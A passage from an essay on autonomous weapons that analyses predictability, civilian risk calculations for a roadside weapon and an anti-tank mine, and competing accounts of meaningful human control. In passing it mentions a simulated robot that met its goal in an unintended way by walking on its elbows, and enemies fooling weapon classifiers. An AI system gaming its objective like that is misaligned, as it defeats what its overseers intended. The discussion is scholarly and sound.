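On that measure, a sufficiently predictable autonomous weapon would be like a ballistic missile. The people who launch the missile know what it will do, even though nobody steers the warhead to a new target on its way down. In a later article in Communications of the ACM, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach similarly accepts that unsophisticated autonomous weapons invite comparison with cruise missiles, whose impact commanders can hardly alter after launch. He also accepts that a ban on such autonomous weapons would start to overlap with campaigns to limit cruise and ballistic missiles.

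He also distinguishes predictability from risk, which he takes to be the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. If two weapons misbehave equally often, but one fires a machine gun and the other launches a nuclear warhead, the second poses a far greater risk. How much unpredictability people should accept therefore depends on what the weapon carries. He expects states to set different limits.

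The measure depends on somebody knowing several things, including that conditions will stay within the limits of the task. This is a fairly safe assumption for a missile that flies for half an hour, but much less safe over thirty days. In an example in Communications of the ACM, Wallach imagines loading explosives onto Big Dog, a four-legged robot, and sending it by satellite navigation to explode at a military outpost. While the robot is walking, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot arrives and explodes as planned, so its behaviour was predictable, but nobody foresaw the change in the target. Wallach thinks a strong requirement of human control would demand a last-minute inspection of the site.

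People also have to agree on what behaviour they expected. The strike on the harvester was what the engineer expected if she thought her weapon would fire at anything that sounds like a tank, but not if she thought it would destroy a tank. With a ballistic missile, the choice of description seldom matters because the crew has picked an aim point and usually knows what is there. A weapon that waits for a type of thing has no such aim point, so it can resemble a ballistic missile only in how predictable the kind of target is.

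The last requirement is the probability itself, which Wallach doubts anyone can estimate for a complex system. Exhaustive testing is very expensive and often impossible, and each software repair can change the system's behaviour in ways that only more testing would reveal. He thinks retesting a system that keeps learning is impossible. He is arguing, in effect, that the measure he proposes can't be estimated for many of the weapons he worries about. It should be easier to estimate for a simple weapon with a fixed sensor.

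### A worked calculation for one road

This example uses invented numbers. A weapon that can fire only once stands beside a road. Each day, an average of *a* military vehicles and *b* civilian vehicles pass it. It strikes each military vehicle with probability *d* and each civilian vehicle with probability *f*. Vehicles arrive independently of one another at steady average rates.

If the weapon could fire again and again, it would hit *ad* military and *bf* civilian vehicles a day on average. Since it fires once, the first hit uses it up. The chance that it hits something within *T* days is 1 − e^(−(*ad*+*bf*)*T*), which starts at zero and climbs towards certainty as the wait lengthens. Given that it hits something, the chance that the vehicle is civilian is *bf*/(*ad*+*bf*). The chance of a civilian strike within *T* days is the product of the two:

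[*bf*/(*ad*+*bf*)] × (1 − e^(−(*ad*+*bf*)*T*))

Suppose military vehicles pass at a rate of one every two days (*a* = 0.5) and the weapon strikes nine in ten of them (*d* = 0.9). Twenty civilian vehicles pass each day (*b* = 20) and the weapon strikes one in a thousand (*f* = 0.001). Then *ad* is 0.45 and *bf* is 0.02. Over thirty days the weapon is almost certain to fire, and the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is 0.02 / (0.45 + 0.02), or about 4%.

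| Situation | Chance that the weapon hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers, thirty days | About 4% |
| Starting numbers, two days | About 3% |
| *f* is really 0.01, thirty days | About 31% |
| No military traffic, thirty days | About 45% |
| No military traffic, two days | About 4% |

Civilians are in more danger when no tanks come, because a tank would have used up the weapon. Without a tank to trigger it, the weapon stays in place while some 600 civilian vehicles drive past, each with a small chance of setting it off.

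A shorter timer protects civilians mainly when the army is wrong about the traffic. If the tanks never come, cutting the wait from thirty days to two lowers the civilian risk from 45% to 4%. If they come as expected, the same cut lowers that risk only from about 4% to about 3%, and it reduces the chance of hitting a military vehicle from about 96% to 58%.

An engineer can calculate the risk from these numbers. The average wait is about two days, but roughly one weapon in ten is still waiting after five. A commander who places one on each of a hundred similar roads should expect about four to hit civilian vehicles, and can be nearly certain that at least one will, but he cannot say which weapon, which vehicle or which day.

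The 4% risk figure covers only strikes. It counts a tractor with one driver and a bus with forty passengers as one civilian vehicle each, although Wallach's formula for risk would treat them very differently. It also omits the blocked road to the hospital, and it does not establish whether a 4% risk is acceptable or lawful.

### How anyone would know *f*

The calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the civilian error rate, *f*, is the hardest to measure because errors should be rare. Suppose testers drive 300 civilian vehicles past the weapon and it never fires. This would happen about 74% of the time if *f* were 0.001, and about 5% of the time if *f* were 0.01. The result is encouraging, but at 95% confidence it barely rules out an *f* of 0.01, which raises the risk from 4% to 31%. Ruling out anything above 0.001 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 passes without a shot,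 by vehicles like the ones that will use the road.

More complicated machines need much more testing. The ICRC notes that developers of self-driving cars may need millions or billions of kilometres of driving to gather enough data on rare situations, and even then they cannot know what share of the possible situations they have tested. It concludes that any assessment of an autonomous system's predictability is an estimate, and asks what users should make of software that reports an object as "94% pedestrian". Simulation allows more trials, but its builders must already know which situations are critical and how to reproduce them.

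### What makes the numbers change

Even a perfect measurement gives *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* only as they were when it was made, so the engineer needs them to stay roughly the same for as long as the weapon waits.

#### Changed surroundings

The error rate depends on the traffic as well as the weapon, because it is an average over the vehicles that pass. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty daily civilian vehicles are cars, which never set the weapon off, and one is a harvester, which does so once in fifty passes. The average is one in a thousand. At harvest time, ten of the twenty are harvesters. The average becomes one in a hundred, and the thirty-day risk rises from 4% to 31%, although the weapon and the number of vehicles are unchanged. This illustrates the ICRC's point that predictability and reliability depend on the task and the environment as well as on a system's technical design.

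The inputs can also change together, making the weapon most dangerous to civilians when it no longer has any military use. If the enemy retreats, the tanks leave and the farmers come home. With no military traffic and forty civilian vehicles a day at the original error rate, the thirty-day risk is about 70%. A truce would have much the same effect.

A long wait without a strike suggests that the forecast of traffic was wrong. In the invented valley, the weapon fired on the nineteenth day. If tanks had been using the road at the rate in the calculation, the chance of eighteen days passing without a strike would have been only about one in 3,000, so the scouts had probably been wrong about the traffic. An engineer with a radio link could notice the silence and switch the weapon off. If she had initially thought there was a one-in-five chance that no tanks would come at all, then after a week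 without a strike she should raise that to about 85%, using the same traffic rate for the case where tanks do come. But the engineer in the valley has no link, so she cannot tell whether the weapon is still waiting or has already fired.

#### Deception

Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made a self-driving car's image-recognition software mistake it for a speed-limit sign. Few people on a city street try to fool cars, but the ICRC argues that in war, users have to assume the enemy is always trying to fool their weapons. Soldiers could waste the roadside weapon by playing a recording of a tank through a loudspeaker, or muffle their tanks so that it doesn't detect them.

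Deception is harder to include in a calculation than bad weather, because the enemy looks for the cases where the weapon fails and produces more of them. An error rate measured in tests without deception is of little help in predicting how often the enemy will cause these failures.

#### Worn sensors

Wallach remarks that old and poorly maintained systems become less reliable, and a weapon left alone for a month gets no maintenance. Mud can get into its microphone, its battery can weaken, and a loose bracket can start to rattle. Civilians would be safer if the weapon lost sensitivity equally to everything, but they can be at greater risk if it only becomes worse at detecting tanks. Suppose that mud reduces *d*, the chance of striking a tank, from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves *f* unchanged. The thirty-day risk to civilians triples, from about 4% to about 12%, because more tanks pass without using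 up the weapon. Muffled tanks would have the same effect.

#### Image classifiers and unfamiliar scenes

Replacing the microphone with a camera and an image classifier might greatly lower the error rate in tests, but it also adds a way for that rate to change. Developers train a classifier on labelled pictures and, in most civilian uses, stop its learning before they release it. It then applies the patterns from those pictures to whatever the camera records. Its test results are a good guide only while new scenes resemble the old ones. When the new scenes start to differ, specialists call it distributional shift.

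UNIDIR says a classifier might give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. Many classifiers have to divide their confidence among the labels their developers supplied, so a harvester half covered by a tarpaulin might be labelled a tank because no other label fits better. Developers can program the weapon to hold its fire below some level of confidence, but UNIDIR warns that this safeguard may fail if the machine cannot determine its own uncertainty.

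*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities, and the calculation shows why a user would want both. As long as nothing changes, the engineer can rely on the error rate without knowing what causes the errors. Once the harvest begins, she has to judge whether the old rate still applies, which requires some idea of what the software responds to. With the simple acoustic weapon, she can guess that heavy engines will cause errors, but a deep neural network, the usual kind of software for recognising images, does not explain its answers.

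#### Software that keeps learning

Some software keeps learning during use, which would let it adapt to new surroundings. But UNIDIR points out that such a system soon differs from the one people tested. If a roadside weapon adjusted itself every night to the background noise of its valley, by the nineteenth day it would have an error rate that nobody had measured.

A system that learns by trial and error may also achieve its goal in a way nobody wanted. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose goal was to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows.

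According to the ICRC, even software that follows fixed rules and does not learn becomes less predictable as designers add sensors and more complicated processing. Swarms are even harder to predict because the machines react to one another as well as to their surroundings.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that the data problems of military autonomous systems lead to failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The risk of such failures can still sometimes be estimated. A bus company cannot foresee how its next breakdown will happen, but it knows fairly well how many it will have this year because it has long run similar buses on similar roads. Autonomous weapons mostly lack such a record. According to Holland Michel, conflict is a harsh, changing and hostile setting for collecting data, so performance in the field may not match performance in tests.

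### What self-driving cars have shown so far

Recent warnings about such failures are common, but measurements are much scarcer. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists poor, scarce and biased data among the causes of unpredictable and possibly unlawful outcomes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons with modern AI may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. Kuntz (2025) writes that the US Defense Department does not appear to be developing the tools it needs to systematically assess the accuracy of its AI, let alone predict it. Armed forces are also reluctant to share information about failures.

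That reluctance led Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, to look at cars instead. American companies must report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorts the Californian crashes of 2023 by cause:

| Cause of the crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection, where the car brakes for something that is not there | 50% |
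| Unexpected actions by other people | 33% |
| Missed detection of a real obstacle | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

According to Cummings, the developers had anticipated only the missed detections and the planning mistakes, which together account for 17% of the crashes. The other two problems emerged only after the cars were on real roads. False detections still have no known remedy. Nobody is sure what causes them, although there is some evidence that shadows do, and a low sun may contribute. A camera left beside a road for thirty days would be exposed to a low sun about sixty times, at sunrise and sunset each day.

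The most serious case she describes began when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in late 2023 and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car. The self-driving car detected the pedestrian and braked hard but still struck her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. Although its accelerometers had registered the collision, it pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Designers can hardly list every such situation beforehand. More recently, Waymo had to recall all its self-driving cars because they kept going around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States.

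These figures are evidence about which failures to expect, but they can't be used to estimate *f* because they are shares of crashes, and a car that rarely crashed could have the same shares. The 50% may also be too high. Cummings infers possible false detections from crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended the self-driving car, but about 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end crashes, so some of these may be due to ordinary tailgating. Most autonomous weapons now in service use simpler, rule-based software, as Cummings says of AI in weapons generally. The comparison with self-driving cars is closest for weapons that identify targets by camera.

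She recommends building physical test ranges, because developers who test only in simulation may never discover the failures that nobody thought to simulate. For the roadside weapon, a range with harvesters, mud and a low sun could improve the estimates of *d* and *f*, but it could not provide *a* and *b*, which depend on where the army and the farmers go after the engineer has left.

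## Human control when the last human decision comes before the wait

Accounts of meaningful human control differ on whether the engineer's choices before she left the valley could give her control over the strike on the nineteenth day. None of the accounts below limits how long a weapon may wait.

### Two anti-tank mines

Sauer describes two weapons that make the accounts easier to compare. One is the German PARM, a Cold War design that soldiers hide beside a road, on a tripod, with a thin fibre-optic cable in the path of traffic. A sensor measures the light in the cable. When a tank drives over the cable and squeezes or breaks the fibre, PARM fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of the tank. PARM switches itself off after a certain period, but nobody can switch it off remotely before then.

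The successor is imaginary, though Sauer says some mines now entering the market work in much the same way. The successor keeps the cable and adds a heat-sensing camera, a sound sensor and machine-learning software. Soldiers can switch it on and off through an encrypted radio network. If its target profile is a Russian T-72 tank, it fires only when something as heavy as a tank presses the cable and has the outline, heat, exhaust and noise of a T-72.

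Neither mine needs a person's approval before it fires. The successor has a more precise target profile and a radio link. On some accounts of control, one of these improvements matters much more than the other.

### Conditions on information and action

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without meaningful control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, similarly hold that a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, has only nominal control. The two papers differ on what else the person in the room would need to have meaningful control.

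In 2013, Article 36 asked for three things. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for attacking each object, the mission and the weapon's effects, including the longer-term ones. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, from 2016, added a condition on the machine and a stricter one on timing. With accountability, the group's conditions are then:

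- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability for the outcome.

A speaker for Article 36 said in an interview that users do not need to be programmers, but they must understand the target profile well enough to know what the weapon will do in its surroundings. The group would prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable for users to know this.

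The old PARM meets the 2013 conditions if placing it counts as starting the attack, but it fails the later ones because nobody can intervene once the soldiers have left. Its successor lets soldiers intervene over the network, but it may fail on transparency because its software is much harder to understand than a cable. The group Article 36 also wants human judgement over individual attacks, and warns that defining "an attack" more and more broadly could leave that judgement with hardly any content. An army that treated a month-long minefield as a single attack would be stretching the definition in this way.

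Horowitz and Scharre ask for less. They studied how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons today and found three common elements:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

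Horowitz and Scharre deliberately leave the power to call off an attack out of their definition of meaningful human control. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts, had demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to rapidly suspend or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody could abort a thrown rock either, and that soldiers have fired without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult. They argue that a definition almost nobody has ever met in war cannot show what is new about autonomy. In their view, a missile that guides itself after launch can be under meaningful control because its trained operators know how it behaves and where it is likely to fail.

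Both mines can pass this test on the day soldiers place them, if the successor's software has been properly tested. The condition on information becomes harder to meet as the wait gets longer. A thrown rock lands before the thrower's information goes out of date, so the comparison supports having no power to abort only when the wait is short. None of Horowitz and Scharre's examples is a mine. Read strictly, their account implies that the wait must end before the user's information stops being sufficient, though they do not state this limit. It may be an hour on one road and a month on another.

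### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take their account from the philosophy of free will and responsibility. They build on "guidance control", a theory of when people are responsible for what they do. As Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, summarises it, a person has guidance control over an action if she can reason it through beforehand, can change course for ethical reasons, and reaches the decision by her own reasoning. Extending this to a person who acts through a machine gives two necessary conditions:

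- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

On this view, people can remain responsible for a decision they delegate to a machine. Someone "in the loop" may still lack control, either because they can influence one part of the process but not the part that matters morally, or because they don't understand what the machine can do.

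The tracking condition separates the two mines fairly sharply. The old PARM responds to a single fact, pressure on the cable. Its users wanted to stop an enemy advance, and if the armies sign a truce, that reason no longer applies, but the mine stays armed. The successor responds to more facts. If "the system" includes the soldiers on the network, the system can also respond to a truce, because they can switch the mine off. It still cannot respond to a crew that has decided to surrender. Tracking has to be a matter of degree, because every sensor misses something morally important and no weapon would otherwise satisfy the condition.

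The old PARM does better on tracing, because the soldiers who place it can understand almost everything about how it works. Soldiers who place its successor may not know what its software will mistake for a tank, and the programmers who have some idea may not know about the road where the soldiers place it. An army could narrow this gap by training the soldiers on the software's known errors.

### A level of control for each weapon and use

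Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard for all weapons. They propose rules of the form "if the weapon attacks this sort of target, in this sort of place, by this method, then people must have this much control". They distinguish five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target, and a person must approve it.
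4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose level 1 or 2 as the default, and states would have to agree on every exception. They think level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons against objects, such as guns that shoot down missiles. For weapons aimed at people or crewed vehicles, they would consider level 3 in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Loitering, learning and swarming are reasons for more control. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on time and space are tight enough that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

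The old PARM is at level 5. It might pass if soldiers armed it for an hour on a narrow road with a tank column already approaching, but probably not if they left it for a month. With an attentive operator, the successor reaches level 4, which is too little human control because tanks have crews. To reach level 3, it would have to send its camera picture to a soldier who approves each shot. The rule is therefore stricter than present law, under which both kinds of anti-tank mine can be lawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise other proposals for risking a ban on weapons that nobody objects to, and anti-tank mines seem a natural candidate for one of their negotiated exceptions.

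They would be cautious about granting one, judging by how they treat the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box on the map. It does not loiter, so the crew must already believe there are targets in the box. Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini find that a link is missing between the person and the target. In 2007, the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided version, which lets a person pick the target, because the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

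They also use a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that helps explain why the length of the wait matters. A commander controls whether something happens if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in those situations without the order. The situations she has to consider differ very little over five seconds, but over thirty days they include a harvest, a retreat and a truce. No order she gives at the start would make the old PARM hit an enemy tank and nothing else in all of those situations. With the successor, she can at least give a second order later.

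### Control by designing, tasking and placing

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people are "always in control" of nearly every autonomous weapon because they design it, give it missions and decide when and where to use it. The views are Deveraux's own, not official policy. Deveraux complains that the debate concentrates on the last moments of a strike and neglects people's earlier decisions. He cites T. X. Hammes, a writer on future warfare, who observes that a human chooses where to put a mine and how much weight will set it off, and then lets it work.

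Deveraux proposes to define the "loop" of human involvement so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. Both versions of PARM meet this definition, but so would a forgotten mine, which Wood's idea of an executed process would also cover. The definition therefore cannot be used to distinguish careful users from careless ones.

The monograph's practical proposals are more demanding than its slogan. They rest on four "pillars":

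- Certification: the people who plan and operate the weapon have trained for it.
- Authority: orders specify which commanders may release it.
- Restrictions: planners limit its targets, area and duration, including how long it may run without human contact.
- Accountability: units report and investigate strikes that go wrong.

A platoon that put out PARMs without training, authority or a map would fail several of these conditions. But certification and authority are complete before the wait begins, and accountability applies afterwards. Only the restrictions affect what happens during the wait. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related objection to the Dutch government, which located control in the planning stage. They argue that the state still owes civilians a duty of care after the launch, but its agents can no longer influence events to fulfil it.

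One of Deveraux's scenarios depends heavily on the restrictions. Drones hover over an enemy supply route as an "aerial minefield", perhaps beyond radio contact, and are allowed to attack when they detect three or more vehicles or a fuel transporter. Three lorries carrying grain would also meet these conditions, so the planners would need good reason to believe that no civilians use the road, and that would have to remain true while the drones waited. Deveraux accepts that strikes could happen without anyone knowing, and suggests time limits and reconnaissance afterwards.

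### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses the wait more directly than the other accounts. It proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient states which treatments she would refuse if she later became unable to decide. An advance control directive would authorise a weapon's behaviour for a period when people cannot direct it, because the weapon is out of contact, acts too fast for them, or acts so slowly that they stop paying attention. Devitt argues that any justified autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

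Each country would settle the details, but Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

1. a description of the weapon, including its weaknesses;
2. the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can work;
3. the missions the directive authorises, and their limits;
4. the legal and other rules that apply;
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
6. who is responsible for which functions, from the manufacturer to the commander;
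7. safety procedures;
8. how to deal with and retrieve a damaged weapon;
9. what the weapon records about itself and its surroundings for later review.

Commanders would write the directive only after rehearsing in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. A slow weapon does almost nothing for long periods, so the simulation would speed it up until people can follow its decisions. The engineer in the valley might go through a simulated month in an afternoon, encounter the harvest and the truce, and have to write down what her weapon should do about each.

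The old PARM could carry out very little of such a directive. The directive could specify where soldiers should place the mine and when they should collect it, but the mine's only sensor is a cable, and it could not keep a useful record of its surroundings. The successor could apply more of the conditions, store its sensor data, and receive a new instruction if the commander changed her mind.

Devitt acknowledges that medical experience with advance care directives is not encouraging. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a lot of evidence that they make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and the possibilities are very hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the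 agreement.

That last feature may be a disadvantage. Relatives and doctors can interpret a patient's directive in light of what has happened to her. A gap in a weapon's directive is more dangerous because, once the weapon is out of contact, no one can do this for it. If the directive doesn't mention refugees, for example, no one will be there to work out what the commander would have wanted. The comparison is more useful for its standard of consent. A patient's directive is invalid if her doctors misled her or told her too little, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. An officer who was told about the tanks but not the harvest would not have properly authorised a month-long deployment.

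### The dispute over "meaningful"

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames some of the diplomatic deadlock on the word "meaningful". The word is so vague that some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises some control by writing part of the targeting code. Holland Michel also finds the word too passive, writing that control cannot be "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". The rules that states are discussing would require a means of intervening and an accountable chain of command, but they would not guarantee that anyone intervenes.

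The proposed replacement is "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness, bias or missing information is affecting her judgement. The weapon's controls could encourage this, for instance by making her check a second source for nearby civilians before she approves an attack. Holland Michel concedes it may be too late to change the term, but suggests investigators could still use mindfulness as a standard after an incident.

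The criticism of the unused kill switch applies directly to the successor mine. The proposed remedy, mindful control, is harder to apply to a long wait, because soldiers can place a mine mindfully but nobody can stay mindful of an empty road for thirty days. Either mindful control rules out such weapons or it applies mainly to the decision to place them, in which case the old PARM may satisfy it as well as the new one does. Advocates of the older phrase have meanwhile added to it. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call for "meaningful human judgement, control and accountability" in the use of software that recommends targets.

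For a wait of about thirty days, the verdicts on the two mines are roughly these:

| Account of control | Old PARM | Imagined successor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable technology, information, timely action, accountability | Fails, since nobody can intervene | Doubtful on transparency |
| Informed decision, sufficient information, tested weapon | Passes while the information holds | Passes while the information holds, if well tested |
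| Tracking | Poor | Better, if someone uses the link |
| Tracing | Passes | Passes if its users understand its errors |
| Level of control set by weapon and use | Fails | Fails, unless a person approves each shot or states agree an exception |
| Designing, tasking and placing | Passes | Passes |
| Advance control directive | Can carry out little of it | Can carry out much of it |
| Mindful control | At placement only | At placement, and while someone is attentive |

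Much of the disagreement is about which decision people have to control. If it is the decision to place the mine, few weapons would do better than a simple one that soldiers understand completely. But the old PARM is unacceptable if people have to control the strike itself, and whether its successor is acceptable depends on its operators.

### Sauer's case for the cleverer mine

Sauer argues that the successor is under more human control than the old mine, although its software does more. He defines meaningful human control by three conditions. Foreseeability means the operator knows enough to foresee the results of activating the weapon. Administrability means she can retake control at any point while it is running. Traceability means people can hold her responsible for the outcome.

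Sauer argues that existing practice has already settled whether these weapons may select their own targets. Anti-tank mines already select and attack vehicles without a person, and states accept them as lawful if they switch themselves off after a time and have no device that makes them explode when somebody tries to remove them. The remaining task is to compare a cruder machine with a better one. A heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press hard enough on one spot of the cable to set off the old PARM. It would not set off the successor, because the truck neither looks nor sounds like a T-72. The extra sensors increase foreseeability, the remote switch increases administrability, and together they increase traceability.

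The comparison is largely convincing, and a good reply to anyone who treats autonomy and control as opposites. But more control than the old PARM may still not be enough. Sauer's second condition requires that the operator can retake control at any point. Nobody can do that with the old PARM, so the weapon he uses as his baseline fails the norm he wants states to write into a treaty. He has wanted a power to abort since at least 2014, the date of an ICRAC statement that Horowitz and Scharre attribute to him. He also admits that he has argued in the past that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, but he thinks this objection has less force here because armies already use such mines.

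The operator can foresee more precisely what kind of vehicle the successor will hit, but not which vehicle. Ukraine's army also drives T-72s, and an allied T-72 could produce all the same sensor readings as an enemy one. The remaining errors may be rarer but, as with any trained classifier, harder for a soldier to predict.

Requiring all the sensors to agree also makes the mine miss more tanks. If each of four sensors independently recognises a real T-72 95% of the time, the mine fires at only about 81% of them. If any three of the four are enough, it fires at almost 99%, but a civilian vehicle then has to resemble a tank in only three respects. Commanders may also cancel out the safety gain by placing the mine on busier roads. A mine with a tenth of the error rate is no safer for civilians on a road with ten times the civilian traffic.

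### False alarms, deception and a cut link

Sauer asks whether a false alarm rate of one in a million is safe enough to certify such a mine, or whether it should be one in ten million. The answer depends on what counts as a single trial. If a trial is one passing civilian vehicle, and 600 pass in a month, a rate of one in a million gives each mine about a 0.06% chance of a wrong strike that month. An army with 10,000 such mines should then expect about six wrong strikes. If a trial is one camera image, at ten images a second, the software classifies about 26 million images in a month, and even a rate of one in ten million would produce two or three false alarms. Most of these would not cause a strike, because the mine cannot fire until something heavy presses the cable.

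Either rate would be very hard to prove. By the same calculation as for the roadside weapon, testers would need about three million civilian passes without a shot to rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence. At a thousand passes a day, that would take more than eight years.

The second difficulty is deception. An enemy might corrupt the software's training data or feed its sensors false readings in the field. Sauer asks whether the mine should keep the cable as an "analog fallback", so that nobody can make it fire at a minivan by tricking the camera. This works well if the cable remains one of several conditions that must all be met, because tricking the camera doesn't make a minivan as heavy as a tank. But if "fallback" means that the mine relies on the cable alone when its camera fails, it could again fire at the truck with the pebble.

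The third difficulty is a cut radio link. Sauer wonders whether the mine should then disable itself, since people have less control over it. Disabling it would let the enemy open a path through the minefield with a jammer, but if it stays active, soldiers lose remote control of it when fighting is most likely. Devitt considers a drone that normally confirms its targets with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses contact, its camera alone may not justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw. Deveraux describes a similar American policy, under which a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits must get new guidance from an operator, destroy itself or return to base.

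A mine can't return to base, but it could disarm itself, say, six hours after its last contact. The enemy would then have to jam it for six hours before gaining anything, and the longest wait out of contact would be six hours instead of thirty days. The right interval depends on how quickly the surroundings can change and how long the enemy can keep jamming. An army that expects day-long jamming would have to accept either a gap in its defences or a day without control.

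### What a recall link adds

An operator who can stop the weapon must still be watching to prevent a particular strike. She has to see the vehicle, recognise that it is the wrong target and send the order to stop, perhaps within seconds. After two uneventful weeks, she probably won't. Devitt compares monitoring very slow systems to watching grass grow or paint dry, because people's attention fades, and with it their sense that they are in charge. Operators have the least reason to keep watching when the mine is reliable and the road is quiet.

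Switching off the weapon because circumstances have changed is much easier, since the operator only has to hear about the change and doesn't have to watch constantly. When a truce is signed, one order can disarm a whole minefield, even if nobody has looked at the camera pictures for days. The old PARM, by contrast, would stay armed until its timer ran out.

The roadside example illustrates how much this depends on checking. Suppose the tanks have left, forty civilian vehicles now pass each day, and the weapon has sixteen days left to run. If nobody checks the road, the chance that the weapon hits one of these vehicles is about 47%, the same as without a link. If someone checks every day and switches the weapon off on finding only civilians, the risk is at most about 4%. With weekly checks, it can be as high as 24%.

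The weapon could do some of the checking. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that can summarize long uneventful periods and alert people to changes. It also hands over to a remote operator when it needs help, for instance to avoid a collision. A mine could likewise report that forty light vehicles and no tanks had crossed the cable since yesterday. This would work better than expecting a soldier to watch a screen continuously, although frequent radio reports might reveal the mine's position.

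The successor's link also lets soldiers switch the mine on remotely, which may matter more than recall. They can place it weeks ahead and leave it off until scouts report a tank column. This cuts the time between activation and strike from weeks to perhaps an hour, so the last human decision rests on recent information. Control improves on nearly every account of it, including Horowitz and Scharre's, which does not require a power to abort. Remote activation would not suit an army that expects to lose radio contact or to be surprised, since a mine that is still off when the tanks arrive is useless.

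### Weapons that move or target people

Sauer calls anti-tank mines a "niche case" and limits his conclusion to stationary weapons that attack objects that are military by nature.

Better sensors mainly make a mine more selective. In a flying weapon, they may also lead users to let it search a larger area for longer, where it will meet more things that nobody tested it on. A flying weapon also can't use a cable to weigh its target. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a newer version of Harpy can search for up to nine hours, and that an enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital in that time. The radar would still match the target profile.

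But a flying weapon can be easier to recall. The drones in Deveraux's aerial minefield could leave to let friendly or neutral traffic pass, and commanders could shut down the minefield without leaving unexploded weapons behind. If the drones stayed over one short stretch of road and kept in contact, they might be under more control than the old PARM. The area they can reach seems to matter more for control than whether they move.

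Sauer's comparison still works if the new weapon replaces an older loitering munition with cruder sensors. But if the weapon replaces a drone whose pilot looks at each target, its software replaces a person's judgement rather than improving on a pressure cable, and the users may well end up with less control.

Sauer's argument starts from an accepted baseline, which weapons that target people lack. In 2024 Sauer counted 164 countries that prohibit anti-personnel mines. A mine that recognised rifles and uniforms would discriminate better than a tripwire and might spare a child, but those countries could not defend it as better than what is already legal.

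Recognising a legitimate target is also harder. The law forbids attacking a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, even if he still has his uniform and rifle. Deveraux cites the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who criticises these weapons, accepts that robots might reliably recognise surrender in some kinds of warfare, and that surrender seldom arises in certain roles. Deveraux expects technology to eventually handle the remaining cases.

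Until it does, a remote switch helps only with changes that someone learns about in time. If a garrison surrenders by radio, its opponents can switch off the mines around it. But if a single soldier walks out with his hands up, they can switch off the mines only if someone is watching him at that moment.

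## Whether a person must decide at the moment of killing

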